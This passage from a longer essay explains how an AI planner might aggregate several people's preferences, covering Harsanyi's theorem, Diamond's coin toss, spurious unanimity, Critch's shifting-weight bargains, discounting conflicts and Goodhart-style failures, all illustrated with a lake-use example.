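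The planner's choice of rule also depends on what it can compare between people. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) works this out for engineers who automate the sharing of scarce resources such as grid capacity. If the planner can tell only who is worse off than whom, then under conditions of equal treatment and equity it should make the worst-off person as well off as possible. For the lake, that rule picks mixed use, where the lowest score is 5, because every other state gives someone a 0. If the planner can compare gains and losses but not levels, the rule is a weighted sum of people's scores. If it can compare both, it may take the average and correct it for inequality. For example, it could rank states by a weighted average of the mean score and the lowest score, which puts mixed use ahead of the protected lake once the lowest score gets more than a sixteenth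 of the weight. If the planner can make no comparisons between people, one person decides everything, unless the planner relaxes independence and measures gains from a fixed benchmark, as some bargaining rules do.

### How could a point for Ben equal a point for Chloe?

The simplest proposal scores each person's worst state on the list as 0 and their best as 1. The lake table already does this on a scale of 0 to 10, and the protected lake's win in the plain sum depends on that scaling. The method treats everybody's stakes as equal, since neither Ben nor Ana can lose more than ten points, even though Ben may stand to lose his living and Ana only a view.

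The result of common scaling also depends on which options are on the list. Suppose the council adds a motorway across the lake. Ana and Ben score it 0, but Chloe thinks it is as far below the resort as the resort is below the fish farm. Her rescaled scores are 0 for the motorway, 5 for the resort, 7.5 for mixed use, 9 for the protected lake and 10 for the fish farm. The totals are now 21 for the resort, 19.5 for mixed use, 19 for the protected lake and 13 for the fish farm. The planner builds the resort, which Chloe likes least of the original four, because her dislike of a motorway that nobody wants raises her score for the resort more than her scores for the other three. Hall and colleagues use a similar case to show that this kind of scaling violates independence.

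Another proposal is to have an observer imagine being in each person's place. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains the economist John Harsanyi's version, in which the observer has an equal chance of taking anyone's place, along with that person's tastes and other traits. The observer must accept Ben's preferences when imagining life as Ben, and Chloe's when imagining life as Chloe. This settles whether it is better to be Ben with a resort or Ben with mixed use, but two sympathetic observers could still disagree about whether it is better to be Ben with a resort or Chloe with a fish farm. Even if they agreed on every such comparison, they could treat the risk differently. *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* (Greaves) contrasts Harsanyi's observer, who maximises expected utility, with the choosers John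 Rawls imagined, who guard against the worst position. With the equal-weight scores, Harsanyi's observer protects the lake, while Rawls's choosers pick mixed use.

A more direct approach is to treat well-being as comparable across people and measure it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk review several measures, each of which depends on a disputable assumption. One counts just-noticeable differences in pleasure and treats each as the same amount of well-being, so a more sensitive person gains more from the same improvement. Another uses hormone levels or the firing rates of neurons, which assumes that the same bodily change matters equally in all circumstances. Health economists sometimes ask how many people would need to receive a small benefit to balance a large benefit to one person. That method assumes that well-being adds up across people, so it can't be used to show that it does.

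Everyday comparisons are cruder but easier to defend. Most people would agree that losing a livelihood is worse than losing quiet mornings, even if they couldn't say how many times worse. Such judgements can rule out some sets of weights, but they may not settle a choice as close as 18 to 17.

The philosopher John Broome holds that amounts of people's good get their meaning from the total, according to passages that Nebel, another philosopher, quotes in an online discussion. On this view, we first judge which states are better overall and then infer how much weight each person's gain has. That could tell us what the weights mean, but it is little help to a planner who needs the weights to find out which state is better overall. Nebel rejects Broome's view and leans towards comparisons that have some independent basis.

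### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 Harsanyi published an argument for adding the agents' scores that starts from choices under risk. It uses the utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which defines scores by preferences between gambles. In that theory, Ana's 7 for mixed use means she is indifferent between mixed use for certain and a gamble with a 70 percent chance of the protected lake, which she scores 10, and a 30 percent chance of the fish farm, which she scores 0. Anyone whose preferences between gambles satisfy a few axioms has a utility scale of this kind and prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected utility.

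Harsanyi assumed that each person satisfies these axioms, that the planner does too, and that all of them use the same probabilities. (People whose probabilities differ cause further trouble.) He added a unanimity condition: if everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is the planner. It follows that the planner's utility is a weighted sum of the individual utilities. Mongin (1994) writes the result as

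u = Σ aᵢuᵢ + b,

where u is the planner's utility, uᵢ is person i's utility, aᵢ is that person's weight and b is a constant. To make sure that the weights are positive, we need a stronger unanimity condition, on which the planner also prefers a gamble that is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof needs only two people and some coin tosses. Let Ana's and Ben's utilities each run from 0 at worst to 1 at best. The planner's score is 0 when both have their worst outcome and 1 when both have their best. It is w when Ana has her best and Ben his worst, and v when the reverse is true.

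1. Give Ana an outcome with utility a and leave Ben at his worst. For Ana this is as good as a gamble with chance a of her best outcome and otherwise her worst. Ben is at his worst either way. By unanimity the planner is indifferent too, so the planner's score is a × w.
2. By the same reasoning, giving Ben an outcome with utility s and leaving Ana at her worst scores s × v.
3. Compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ana her a and Ben his s, and tails gives both their worst. In the second, heads gives Ana her a and Ben his worst, and tails gives Ben his s and Ana her worst. Each person has the same half chance in both tosses, so by unanimity the planner must be indifferent between them.
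4. Let x be the planner's score when Ana gets a and Ben gets s together. The first toss is worth x/2 and the second is worth (aw + sv)/2. Therefore x = aw + sv.

For instance, if a is 0.7, s is 0.5, w is 0.6 and v is 0.4, the planner's score is (0.7 × 0.6) + (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.62.

The third step is the most open to challenge. In the first toss Ana and Ben win or lose together, while in the second, one always ends up behind the other. Anyone who values equality for its own sake has a reason to prefer the first toss, even though neither Ana nor Ben cares which toss the planner uses. Greaves notes that such a person has a principled reason to reject unanimity for gambles. They could still accept it for outcomes that are certain.

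The proof also assumes that Ana's and Ben's fortunes can be combined freely. This assumption fails for the lake, because Ana can't have the whole lake protected while Ben has his resort. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk answer that ethical theory may consider situations that are merely logically possible. Other proofs avoid the assumption, but they require harder mathematics and may not determine a unique set of weights for a given planner.

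The theorem also doesn't determine which weights the planner should adopt. The number w is the planner's judgement of how good it is for Ana to have her best outcome and Ben his worst, and the premises allow any value between 0 and 1. All four sets of weights in the table above satisfy Harsanyi's premises. This freedom is also why his result doesn't contradict Sen's. Weymark (1991), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, classes it as a single-profile theorem, meaning it concerns one fixed set of preferences. So if somebody doubles Ben's scores, the planner can halve his weight and keep the same ranking.

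Harsanyi thought that a rational and impartial planner must act as if it could compare people's gains, even when it lacks the facts to do so properly. If levels of well-being are comparable, the planner can use an impartiality principle, which says that two outcomes are equally good when they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Together with Harsanyi's premises, this principle puts everyone on the same utility scale with equal weights. But to apply it, the planner must already know when two people are equally well off.

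### Is it a sum of well-being?

Harsanyi took his theorem to support utilitarianism, which adds up well-being. Sen and Weymark objected that the theorem adds up von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities and that nothing in it shows that these measure well-being. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) report that Sen considered Harsanyi's theorems hardly relevant to social ethics.

In an example from Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. If two people each have 5 units of well-being, their total utility is about 4.5. If one has 10 units and the other none, total well-being is the same, but total utility is only about 3.2. A planner that adds these utilities satisfies every premise of the theorem, but it isn't utilitarian because it gives priority to people who are worse off.

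The difference can change what happens to the lake. Suppose Ben is cautious about his living and is indifferent between mixed use for certain and a gamble with an 80 percent chance of the resort and a 20 percent chance of the protected lake. His utility for mixed use is then 8 rather than 5, and mixed use beats the protected lake by 20 to 18. Mixed use may give him most of what the resort would, or it may give him only half as much and he dislikes risk. His choices between gambles would be the same in both cases.

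Harsanyi replied that if Sen agreed to maximise a weighted sum of utilities, refusing to call those utilities welfare was a "cumbersome camouflage operation". That misses Sen's point, since Sen believed we have a notion of well-being that doesn't come from gambles. A more substantial reply adds a premise that Broome calls Bernoulli's Hypothesis, on which one prospect is better for a person than another exactly when it has more expected well-being. Equal increases in well-being then correspond to equal increases in utility. The premise is hard to believe at first, because it makes a moderately good life no better than an even chance of doubling its well-being or losing all of it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk support it indirectly by arguing that Harsanyi's premises and impartiality already commit everyone to the same attitude to risk, and that neutrality stands out as the symmetrical one. But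 it is implausible that everyone should share one attitude, so the argument could equally count against the premises.

Greaves calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". On her view, before decision theory, the ordinary meaning of words like "well-being" didn't determine whether one gain was exactly twice another. Several ways of assigning numbers fitted that meaning, and Harsanyi was free to choose the one based on gambles. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, discusses another defence, by Broome and Mathias Risse. Weymark concedes that it identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but doesn't think it provides the normative support Harsanyi needs.

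If Greaves is right, Harsanyi is not mistaken in calling his sum utilitarian. But whatever the sum is called, a planner still has to decide whether Ben's caution should count in favour of mixed use.

### Diamond's coin toss

In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond challenged a different premise, that the planner should maximise expected utility. Suppose the council has one mooring permit, which can't be divided, and Ana and Ben want it equally. Getting the permit scores 1, going without scores 0, and each person's score has equal weight. Giving the permit to Ana produces a total of 1. Tossing a coin gives each person an expected score of one half, which also totals 1. The weighted sum therefore ranks the two options equally, yet the toss seems fairer because it gives Ben a chance.

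Weighting Ana and Ben differently doesn't make the toss the best option. If Ben counts for more, the toss beats giving the permit to Ana but loses to giving it to Ben. A gamble's expected score can never exceed the score of its best possible result, so a planner that prefers the toss to both direct awards isn't maximising the expected value of any scoring of those two results. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe Diamond as denying Independence, which requires that if one prospect is better than another, it remains better when the same chance of a third is mixed into both. This is a condition on gambles and is unrelated to Arrow's condition of the same name.

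The toss seems fairer even when nobody suspects the council of favouritism. This counts against a defender of the sum who says that the toss only protects against favouritism. But giving up expected utility for the planner also creates a problem. Once the coin has landed in Ana's favour, the council must again choose between giving her the permit and tossing a coin. If it looks only at the chances still ahead, it has the same reason as before to toss, and it will never award the permit.

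Broome replied that the example describes the outcomes in too little detail. If the council hands Ana the permit without a toss, Ben goes without and is also treated unfairly, whereas if he loses a toss, he has at least had his chance. These are different states and can have different scores. Suppose the unfairness lowers Ben's score by 0.2. Handing Ana the permit then totals 0.8 and the toss still totals 1, so a planner that maximises the sum tosses the coin. It also has no reason to toss again, because the first toss is now part of the state. The council's broken promise to Ben's family became part of the description of the protected lake in the same way.

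The theorem applies only if the unfairness is bad for Ben. If it were bad without being bad for anyone, the planner could prefer one gamble to another when Ana and Ben were both indifferent, which would violate unanimity. Unfair treatment plausibly harms the person who suffers it, but some people would reject this claim about well-being.

If we may add any feature we like to a state, we can redescribe almost every violation of expected utility so that it no longer counts as one, and the theorem no longer restricts what a planner may prefer. To prevent this, Broome distinguishes two outcomes only when they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Unfairness is such a difference, but the colour of the coin presumably isn't. Somebody therefore has to judge which differences matter before applying the theorem.

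Broome's richer states also create a problem for the proof. Its first step scores a state in which Ana does well and Ben has his worst outcome for certain. Its third step uses the same state as a possible result of a coin toss. If a state's description includes whether Ben had a fair chance, these are two different states, and the score from the first step doesn't carry over to the third. To repair the proof, the planner would have to score, as a certainty, a state in which Ben had an even chance and lost. No plan can guarantee that state before the toss, because a guarantee would take away Ben's chance. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's appeal to what is logically possible doesn't help, because this prospect contradicts itself.

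## Does a combined objective survive different beliefs and long plans?

Harsanyi's theorem gives the planner a weighted sum only when everyone uses the same probabilities. Ana and Ben don't, as their disagreement about the resort and the sewage plant showed. They may also discount the future at different rates, which matters when a plan for the lake runs for decades. Averaging their forecasts can lead the planner to reject a plan that everybody wants, and averaging their discount factors can lead it to abandon its own plan halfway through.

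### Agreement for opposite reasons

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel, although either can back down. Each man scores winning at 1, no duel at 0, and losing, which is fatal, at minus 5. Fighting makes sense only for a man who puts his chance of winning above five sixths, and both do. If each puts his chance at 90 percent, each expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 from the duel and 0 from not fighting.

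Both men prefer the duel, so by the Pareto principle the combined ranking must prefer it too. But a planner that adds their scores gets 1 − 5 = −4 whoever wins, so it would call off the duel without having to predict the winner.

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, uses the term *spurious unanimity* for cases where people rank two acts the same way for conflicting reasons. His example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a fast-growing neighbour. One group in the poor country expects the bridge to bring in so many foreign goods and people that the old way of life will disappear, and welcomes this. The other group treasures the old way of life and expects the bridge to bring only a little extra convenience. Both groups want the bridge, but at least one is wrong about what it will do.

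Such cases are easy to construct. Suppose Ana prefers the protected lake to the resort, and Ben prefers the resort. Ana thinks an event is more likely than not, and Ben thinks it is less likely than not. One plan protects the lake if the event happens and builds the resort if it doesn't, and another plan does the reverse. Both prefer the first plan, because each thinks it will probably bring about the outcome they want. Mongin works within Leonard Savage's theory of choice under uncertainty, in which each agent has personal probabilities and maximises expected utility. He shows that if two people's probabilities differ at all, and they rank one pair of outcomes in opposite ways, there are infinitely many cases of spurious unanimity between them.

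### Why no average respects every agreement

Economists knew about the conflict before Mongin identified its source. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) considered a group that forms its beliefs only from its members' beliefs and its values only from their values, then maximises expected utility. They proved that such a group can respect unanimous beliefs and always reach Pareto-optimal decisions only if it adopts one member's beliefs.

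A small case shows how these requirements push the planner towards favouring one person. Suppose the town has a fund for the shore, which Ana would spend on reed beds and Ben on holiday cabins. Each scores control of the whole fund at 1 and control of none of it at 0. Ana is 90 percent sure that visitor numbers will fall next summer, and Ben is 90 percent sure that they will rise. If the council promises the whole fund to whoever is right, each expects a score of 0.9. Both therefore prefer this bet to a joint project that each scores at 0.8.

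Let the planner give Ana's score a weight of w and Ben's a weight of 1 − w, and let p be its own probability that visitor numbers will fall. It scores the bet at

pw + (1 − p)(1 − w)

and the joint project at 0.8. If it averages the two forecasts, so that p is 0.5, the bet scores 0.5 whatever the weights. If it weights the two residents equally, the bet again scores 0.5, whatever the forecast. To rank the bet first, the planner has to side with the same person on both forecast and values. Even if it adopts Ana's forecast outright, her weight must exceed 0.875. If each resident scored the joint project at 0.89, her weight would have to exceed 0.9875. As the project's score approaches 0.9, the planner has to copy one resident completely.

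In 1995, Mongin proved a more general theorem, which assumes that the individuals and the planner all obey Savage's axioms. If the planner must respect unanimous strict preferences, it has to copy either one person's probabilities or one person's utilities. If it must also respect unanimous indifference, and side with anyone who has a strict preference when nobody opposes it, no rule exists. The theorem needs technical conditions which, as Mongin explains, roughly ensure that the Pareto principle applies to at least one genuine agreement and at least one spurious one. The proof fails without the spurious case.

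Most writers on the theorem keep the axioms for the planner and give up the Pareto principle. Mongin notes that this choice needs its own defence, because nobody has shown that a planner for many people must reason like a single rational person. His argument against the principle doesn't rely on that claim. He argues that the planner should have reasons for its ranking and, if it serves the residents, must draw those reasons from theirs. When residents share a preference but their reasons for it conflict, the planner has no common reason to adopt that preference, and no reason to rank the options the other way either.

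People may still be entitled to get what they unanimously ask for. Mongin treats this as a separate principle of democratic sovereignty, which concerns what citizens decide rather than what they prefer. A council might therefore have to build a bridge that everyone voted for, even though the vote is poor evidence that the bridge is a good idea.

### Restricting the Pareto principle

Like Harsanyi, Gilboa and colleagues require the planner to be indifferent between options whenever everyone else is, but only if everyone agrees on the probability of every outcome under each option. The requirement doesn't apply to the duel, because the two men disagree about who will win.

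This condition holds exactly when the planner's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of theirs. Harsanyi's theorem already gives the result for utilities. The result for probabilities is more surprising, because the condition applies only to events whose probabilities everyone agrees on.

The proof starts with an event that everyone thinks has a probability of one half. Consider a plan that protects the lake if the event happens and builds the resort otherwise, and another plan that does the reverse. Each resident is indifferent between the two plans, so the planner must be too. Unless the planner values the two states equally, it must also give the event a probability of one half. The rest of the proof extends this result to all other events and shows that the planner's probabilities must be a weighted sum of the individuals' probabilities.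 The theorem allows weights of zero, so further conditions are needed to guarantee everyone some influence.

Gilboa and colleagues claim only that society can't justify the duel by pointing out that both men want it, not that the duel shouldn't take place. They also cite Howard Raiffa's example of a panel whose experts all prefer one option, although their averaged probabilities and utilities favour another. Raiffa thought the decision should follow the averages.

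But averaging forecasts can go badly wrong when people have private information. Mongin gives an example with an urn that holds mostly black balls. Suppose 10 percent are white. Two people each draw a ball in secret and put it back, and an observer asks them how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls between them. Someone who drew a white ball thinks the other person probably drew a black one, and answers 10 percent. If both answer 10 percent, the average is also 10 percent. But the observer can work out from their answers that both drew white balls, so the number is certainly even.

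If the two people heard each other's answers, they would work this out too and change their forecasts. The example is therefore a stronger objection to averaging opinions that people have not yet compared than to averaging opinions that still differ after they have shared what they know.

New evidence causes another problem, because the planner's forecast depends on whether it averages Ana's and Ben's probabilities before or after updating on the evidence. Ana's odds that visitor numbers will fall are 9 to 1, or 90 percent, and Ben's are 1 to 9, or 10 percent, so the average is 50 percent. Suppose both then see early booking figures that are twice as likely if numbers are going to fall as if they aren't. Ana's odds rise to 18 to 1, or about 95 percent, and Ben's to 2 to 9, or about 18 percent, so the average is now about 56 percent. If the planner had instead applied the same evidence to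 its own 50 percent, it would have reached about 67 percent.

*Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) shows that a group can both maximise expected utility and update consistently if it combines values linearly and beliefs geometrically. In this example, the geometric average is the square root of the product of the odds. It gives even odds before the booking figures and odds of 2 to 1 (67 percent) afterwards, whether the planner averages or updates first. Dietrich finds that, among continuous rules that meet a minimal Pareto condition, only these linear-geometric rules allow the group to do both.

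### Shifting weight to the better forecaster

The planner could instead keep the full Pareto principle and give up having beliefs of its own. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) takes this approach for two parties deciding whether to build one machine to act for both. The parties might be two nations considering a powerful AI system, or a couple buying a household robot. Either party may get its own machine if it expects too little from the shared one, so each judges the deal by its own beliefs.

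Critch calls a plan Pareto optimal if no other plan gives both parties a higher expected utility, when each uses its own probabilities. Any such plan maximises

w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂]

for some weights w₁ and w₂, where E₁ is the first party's expectation and U₁ is that party's utility. Now suppose the machine observes something, o, to which the parties had given probabilities P₁(o) and P₂(o). Each expectation is a sum over possible observations, so the part of the plan that covers what to do after o must maximise

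w₁P₁(o)E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂P₂(o)E₂[U₂ | o].

The machine multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party assigned to what actually happened. As evidence comes in, it therefore gives more weight to the utility of whichever party predicted better.

Suppose Ana and Ben start with equal weights in the shore fund case. If visitor numbers fall, the weights become 0.9 for Ana and 0.1 for Ben, and she gets the whole fund. If numbers rise, he gets it. Each expects 0.9 of the fund from this plan and only 0.5 from an equal split. If the plan covers a second summer and Ana is right again about a similar disagreement, her weight becomes 81 times Ben's.

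Critch proves that fixed weights can't replace weights that shift toward whoever predicts correctly. Suppose Alice and Bob each score a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90 percent sure that the robot's camera will show the cake with a red tint, while Bob is 90 percent sure of a green one. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever is right, each expects 27. A robot with equal fixed weights always cuts the cake in half, because 20 + 20 is more than 30, so each expects only 20. Other fixed weights can favour Alice or Bob, but not whichever of them predicted correctly, so at least one of them always expects less than 27. If Alice and Bob had the same beliefs, the weights would never change and Harsanyi's sum would be enough.

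Influence shifts toward accurate people because the parties are willing to bet against each other, and the machine in effect settles the bets. Critch doesn't assume that accurate people deserve more influence. Relying on these bets leaves Critch's formula open to the objection from spurious unanimity. With equal weights, the formula scores the duel at 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 and staying at home at 0, so the machine would let the two men fight.

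Critch developed the approach further with Nishant Desai and Stuart Russell in 2018. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, objects that their bargaining construction gives a socially suboptimal result when the robot is better informed than the people it serves. If the robot knows that red and green are equally likely, it expects the bet to be worth 15 each to Alice and Bob, and half a cake to be worth 20. It would then be following an agreement that it knows is worse for both of them than splitting the cake. Pitis concludes that it would be better to try to bring people's probabilities together.

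Critch assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs, have already taken them into account, and still disagree. He acknowledges that this is unrealistic when one party has seen evidence the other hasn't. He also notes that a plan can be Pareto optimal even if it ignores one party completely, so the parties still have to bargain over the starting weights.

Whether the shifting weights are acceptable depends on the planner's purpose. If Ana and Ben are free to walk away, they may agree only to a plan that each expects to gain from. The weights are harder to justify for a council responsible for their welfare. Under Critch's rule, it could give Ben's livelihood a ninth of the weight of Ana's view because he misjudged one summer.

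### A planner that changes its mind

Different discount factors can cause trouble even when everyone has the same forecast. Suppose the town can take ten tonnes of fish from the lake in year 1, or let the fish grow and take fourteen tonnes in year 2. Ana and Ben value a tonne equally, but Ana's yearly discount factor is 0.9 and Ben's is 0.5. A planner that gives them equal weight averages their discounted values.

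| Value of one tonne, seen from year 0 | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Ben | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Average | 1 | 0.7 | 0.53 |

In year 0, the planner scores ten tonnes in year 1 at 7 and fourteen tonnes in year 2 at 7.42, so it decides to wait. In year 1, it scores ten tonnes now at 10 and fourteen tonnes next year at 14 × 0.7 = 9.8, so it lets the town fish. The planner reverses its decision although nobody has learned anything new, Ana still wants to wait, and Ben still wants to fish in year 1.

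The reversal happens because Ben's discounted values shrink faster than Ana's. The average falls by 30 percent over the first year but only by about 24 percent over the second, and far in the future it falls by hardly more than Ana's 10 percent a year. The planner is therefore patient about distant choices and impatient about immediate ones, which economists call *present bias*. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, prove that any weighted sum has this bias if at least two people with positive weight discount differently and everyone values consumption the same way. If people's discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the combined weight on year t is exactly 1/(1 + t), the hyperbolic curve that researchers often use to describe present bias in individuals.

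People who plan for others make similar choices. In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, Jackson and Yariv (2014) had subjects choose streams of payoffs for other subjects with different discount factors, without affecting their own payoffs. Three quarters of these planners showed a present bias, and fewer than 2 percent were time consistent. Roughly a third chose as if they were maximising the sum of the others' payoffs, while the rest also cared about inequality. Planners with a present bias of their own might have made some of the same choices, so the present bias can't be attributed entirely to adding up payoffs. But the total and the spread of the payoffs explained most of individual planners' choices.

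Replacing the sum with another formula doesn't help. Jackson and Yariv (2015) prove that if agents have different discount factors, any collective utility function that respects unanimity and is time consistent must follow a single agent's preferences. They call a function time consistent if its ranking of two streams stays the same when both start one period later and doesn't depend on periods in which the streams are identical. A planner that maximizes the welfare of the worst-off person therefore fails too, and majority voting can produce cycles in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

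Zuber (2011), in *The aggregation of preferences*, reaches a related result about planners that respect the Pareto principle. Such a planner can ignore the past and still be time consistent only if individual utilities are additive and the planner maximises a weighted sum of them. If the planner must also treat a delay the same way whenever it begins, everyone must have the same constant discount rate. Zuber concludes that real preferences are unlikely to meet these conditions.

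### Carrying the weights forward

The planner can avoid the reversal by remembering how it valued the catches at the start. From year 0, Ana's score for a tonne in year 1 counts at 0.9 and Ben's at 0.5. If the planner keeps these as its weights when year 1 arrives, ten tonnes now score

0.9 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 14,

and fourteen tonnes next year score

0.9 × 0.9 × 14 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 14 = 14.84.

It still waits. Both totals are exactly twice what they were in year 0, so the ranking can't change.

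This doesn't contradict the theorems, because the planner no longer uses the same ranking in every year. In *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, Millner and Heal (2016) separate time consistency, which means sticking to the plan, from time invariance, which means judging the years ahead by the same rule at every date. They show that a planner for people with different discount rates can be time consistent if it gives up time invariance. They also argue that when individuals discount at constant rates, their choices provide no guidance on which of the two the planner should keep.

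Pitis derives the rule for an AI system that serves several objectives. Let V₁ and V₂ be two agents' values for everything from the next step onwards, γ₁ and γ₂ their discount factors, and w₁ and w₂ their weights. The planner now values the future at w₁γ₁V₁ + w₂γ₂V₂. If it uses the same weights at the next step, it will value the same future at w₁V₁ + w₂V₂. These two expressions rank every possible future alike only if γ₁ and γ₂ are equal. If they differ, the planner can stay consistent by changing its weights at the next step to w₁γ₁ and w₂γ₂, or to both of these multiplied by the same positive number.

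Pitis illustrates the rule with someone torn between work and play. A period of play is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and a period of work is worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Working forever is worth 3, playing once and then working forever is worth 3.2, and playing forever is worth 1. The best plan is to play once and then work, but if the person repeats the same calculation each day, they will play every day and never work. If they instead carry the weights forward, play is weighted by 0.5 and work by 0.9 on the second day. Playing again and then working is now worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, while starting work at once is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so the person starts work.

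Pitis's planner adjusts weights much as Critch's machine does. Critch's machine multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party gave to what happened, and Pitis's planner multiplies each agent's weight by that agent's discount factor. In both cases, people have less say in a situation if they cared less about it in advance because they thought it unlikely or distant.

Carrying weights forward can disadvantage impatient people. After ten years, Ben's weight is less than a third of one percent of Ana's. He cared little about year 10 when the plan began, but he cares about it fully once it arrives. The planner puts the earlier Ben's preferences ahead of the later Ben's. Pitis describes the general problem as a dictatorship of the first period and argues that a generation should not be bound by its ancestors' preferences.

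As one remedy, he considers resetting the weights after a fixed number of steps. In the example of work and play, this means playing again after every reset. He prefers to let the old weights fade gradually by mixing in fresh ones at each step. He tests this on a person who slowly comes to value an occasional day of play. With 98 percent of the carried weights kept at each step, the best plan is to play once, work for 50 steps and then play every tenth step. The original planner values this plan at 3.198, almost the full 3.2, so in this example later preferences gain influence with little loss to that planner. With none of the old weights kept, the person plays for five steps before settling into the same rhythm, and the value drops to 2.635.

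### Is an objective with a memory still consequentialist?

A consequentialist objective scores outcomes, and an outcome can be a complete history, so the plan for the fish is consequentialist. In year 0 the planner gives every possible stream of catches a single score, using 0.7 for year 1 and 0.53 for year 2, and picks the best stream. The carried weights only keep it maximising the same score in later years. Because Ana's and Ben's discount factors are constant, the planner needs to remember only how long ago the plan began, not what has happened since. If their discount factors depended on events, as Pitis's mathematics allows, it would also need a record of those events.

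But it is strange for a theory of what is good to depend on a plan's starting date. Two councils might look after identical lakes for identical residents, one with a plan drawn up last year and the other with a plan drawn up today. The first leaves the fish to grow and the second lets the town catch them, although the same futures are open to both. Both councils are consequentialist in form, but it is hard to see why the age of a plan should make one of these futures better.

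Critch's machine fits the definition less easily, because it judges Ana's utility by her forecast and Ben's by his, while the standard rule multiplies all scores by one set of probabilities. Critch shows that we can restore a single set by imagining a hidden coin. The coin determines both whose beliefs about the world are correct, Ana's or Ben's, and that the same person's utility is the right one to pursue. The machine can then maximise expected utility in the ordinary way, treating each observation as evidence about the coin. Critch calls the coin a fiction that links what is true to what ought to be done. It would probably fail Broome's test for adding detail to a state, because it corresponds to no real difference between outcomes.

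It is more natural to see Critch's machine as carrying out a bargain. Suppose Ana and Ben each value the whole shore fund at 30 and half of it at 20, as with the cake. Once visitor numbers have fallen, giving Ana everything produces a total value of 30, while splitting the fund equally would produce 40. The machine still gives her everything because of an agreement made before the summer. A consequentialist can defend building the machine by pointing out that both residents expected to do better from it than from an equal split. But when the time comes to pay Ana, the machine has to treat the agreement as binding, much as a person keeps a promise after it has stopped being useful.

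## What does hard optimisation do to agents whose evaluations are missing or misweighted?

Critch's machine serves the parties to a bargain. If Ana and Ben commission it without Chloe, its objective ignores her, although she lives by the same lake. Other objectives include everyone but give somebody too little weight. Either mistake may do little damage if the planner compares a few plans and settles for a decent one. The damage is likely to be greater if the planner searches hard for the highest score, because taking from people the objective omits or undervalues is an easy way to raise the score.

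### Leaving one resident out

Each row below leaves out one resident's scores for the lake and adds up the rest.

| Left out | Protected lake | Resort | Fish farm | Mixed use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 18 | 16 | 13 | 17 |
| Ana | 8 | 10 | 13 | 10 |
| Ben | 18 | 6 | 10 | 12 |
| Chloe | 10 | 16 | 3 | 12 |

Without Ana, the planner builds the fish farm. Without Ben, it protects the lake, and without Chloe, it builds the resort. In each case, the missing resident scores the result 0. This happens without the planner aiming to harm anyone, because each resident's worst state happens to be another's favourite and the planner doesn't count the only person who would have objected strongly.

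Leaving out Ana lowers the full sum by 5 points, and leaving out Chloe lowers it by 2. When excluded, Ana loses 10 points and Chloe loses 8, but other people's gains offset much of these losses. Leaving out Ben changes nothing, because the planner protects the lake whether or not it counts him. Being part of the sum gives Ben some influence, but it doesn't guarantee him anything.

### One resident's scores as a guide to another's

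A planner that follows only Ben's scores may still produce results that Chloe likes, if what pleases him usually pleases her. His evaluation then works as a proxy for hers. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which the link between a proxy and a goal can break: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The same mechanisms can operate when one resident supplies the scores and another lives with the result, although Manheim and Garrabrant are writing about a goal that the planner intends, and a planner that ignores Chloe does not intend to satisfy her.

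*Regressional* failure requires only that the measure, M, match the goal, G, imperfectly. In the simple model, M = G + noise. Suppose M is Ben's score for a project and G is Chloe's, both measured from the average. The noise is then whatever affects his score but not hers. The project Ben scores highest probably ranks first partly because of the noise. If G and the noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a project that Ben scores 4 points above average is, on average, only 2 points above average for Chloe.

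Chloe still gains in this case, though less than Ben's scores suggest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, and calls this the easiest kind of failure to beat, because the planner can use Bayes' rule to discount extreme scores. However, no discount will turn Ben's favourite project into Chloe's. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that her gain can become a loss if very large differences between their scores are common enough.

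In *extremal* failure, the planner reaches states unlike any in which people observed the link. Suppose the town has never had more than a hundred visitors a day, and up to that number each extra visitor benefited both Ben and Chloe, because the fares kept the ferry running. A planner that follows Ben's scores might bring in five thousand a day, and Chloe would lose her quiet mornings. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is the relationship between wind speed and height, which changes above a certain layer of the atmosphere. A formula based only on measurements near the ground could be right there and still be wrong higher up.

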